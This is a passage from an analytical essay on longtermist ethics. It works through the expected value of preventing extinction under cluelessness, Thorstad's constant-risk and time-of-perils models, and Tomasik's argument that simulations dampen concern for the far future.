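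The preprint applies this to a published proposal to spend $250 billion on healthcare systems to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 percent. The original calculation put the loss from extinction at 10¹⁶ years of life. Counting only people alive today leaves 4 × 10¹¹ years, which makes each year saved 25,000 times as expensive. On five of the six estimates, the proposal then does less good per dollar than the best global health charities.

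But a small departure from complete ignorance reverses the result. If the future has a 50.1 percent chance of being good, and the possibilities are otherwise evenly spread, the expected gain is a thousandth of 10¹⁶, or 10¹³ years. That is 25 times the benefit to people alive today. A 49.9 percent chance gives an equal expected loss, so preventing extinction would do far more harm than good. Both Bostrom's conclusion and its opposite therefore depend on judging the chance that the next billion years will be good to within a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody can do.

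Non-human minds make it harder still. The preprint notes that a leading estimate, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, leaves them out. Suppose each good year of human life, worth +1, brings with it m years of life for animals or digital minds, with an average welfare of w. The total is then

1 + m × w

If there are a hundred such years for each human year, an average of −0.01 cancels the human benefit, and an average of +0.01 doubles it. *Axiological Cluelessness* treats these minds as a reason for doubt but omits them from its cost calculation. Judging by the earlier model with neurons and square roots, including them would mostly show how much the result depends on the choice of weights.

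### A future too short to be astronomical

Two further arguments reduce the stakes for both sides. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from the high estimates of danger that people often give as a reason to prevent extinction. He uses a simple model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Let v be the value of one century and r the chance, in every century, of a catastrophe that ends everything. The future is then worth

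v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent per century, this is only four times the value of a single century, but at 0.1 percent it is 999 times that value.

Suppose we reduce the risk by a fraction f, but only in this century. Our chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth this century plus the future after it, or v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. Multiplying the two gives f × v. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 percent is therefore worth as much as halving it from 2 to 1 percent, and even eliminating it is worth only v, the value of one century. The size of the risk cancels out because a higher risk gives us more to prevent but also makes a later catastrophe more likely, which leaves less future to save.

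Bostrom valued a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk at more than ten million years of delay. With a constant risk of 20 percent, the same reduction is worth only 0.01 × v/0.2, or 0.05 centuries, which is five years.

The algebra also holds when v is negative. If each century is bad, the future contains four bad centuries instead of millions, and preventing extinction this century adds at most one more. This also weakens Tomasik's case for improving colonization instead of delaying it. Under the earlier assumptions, a century of delay prevented as much suffering as an improvement of one part in ten million. With a constant 20 percent risk, the same delay prevents as much as a 20 percent improvement.

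The stakes rise if later centuries are worth more than this one, for example because populations grow. The table shows the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, measured in present centuries:

| Value of later centuries | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Proportional to the number of centuries | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Proportional to its square | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

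Even rapid growth produces astronomical stakes only if the risk is low. Thorstad thinks people who believe the present risk is high can best defend astronomical stakes with the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that we live in an unusually dangerous period that will soon end. If the risk stays at 20 percent per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01 percent, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth about three centuries, and if it lasts 50, about a tenth of one. Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon enough.

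Someone who believes that settling many star systems would make civilization nearly indestructible can reject his model, and then both an extremely good and an extremely bad future are possible again. The model is also less neutral if good and bad societies last for different lengths of time. A stable tyranny with a 0.1 percent risk per century would last another 999 centuries on average, while a free society with a 20 percent risk would last another four.

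### Simulated Earths

The other argument depends on whether we live in a simulation. Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations die out before they can simulate their ancestors, almost none of them choose to do it, or most people with experiences like ours are simulated. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, considers what altruists should do if many copies of us are in simulations. He expects most of these simulations to be short, because a computer can run many short ones with the computing power needed for one long one. A simulated Earth that stops next century will never colonize anything, so work on its distant future is wasted, while helping someone today works in every copy.

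He compares the value of influencing the far future with the value of helping in the near term using this ratio:

T × D / (E/N + F)

- T is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of future experience than present experience, because future minds may have more intense feelings. He guesses 10,000.
- D is a discount for how much harder the far future is to influence, which he sets at one in a thousand.
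- E/N is the amount of experience on Earth in the near term divided by the amount an average civilization will eventually create, perhaps 10⁻³⁰.
- F is the share of all future experience that takes place in simulations of planets about to colonize space. He guesses one in a million.

Without simulations, F is zero and the far future matters 10³¹ times as much as the near term. With his guess for F, simulations reduce this ratio by a factor of 10²⁴, but the far future still matters ten million times as much. Given his values for T and D, the ratio can't fall below 10, because F can't exceed 1. The near term matters more only if the far future is also much harder to influence, or feelings there are less intense, than he supposes.

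We needn't be confident that we are simulated. If there is only a 1 percent chance that F is around one in a million, the ratio rises to about a billion, still far below 10³¹. That is because Tomasik thinks of himself as all his copies at once, so even a small chance of an enormous number of copies makes near-term help very valuable.

Tomasik got the idea from Stafforini, who had pointed out that human extinction would be much less serious than it seems if our descendants might run such simulations. Tomasik, who would probably prefer that nobody colonize space, saw that the point applied equally to his own efforts to make the future less bad, because a short simulation doesn't have 10³⁸ people in its future, whether happy or miserable.

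But the discount D may differ between the two sides. Tomasik's figure includes a factor of a hundred for the chance that later generations, or the AIs they build, will override the values we promote today. Extinction can't be overridden, so people who want to prevent it may need a smaller discount. If they drop that factor completely, the far future matters a billion times as much to them as the near term, compared with ten million times for someone trying to change the future's values.
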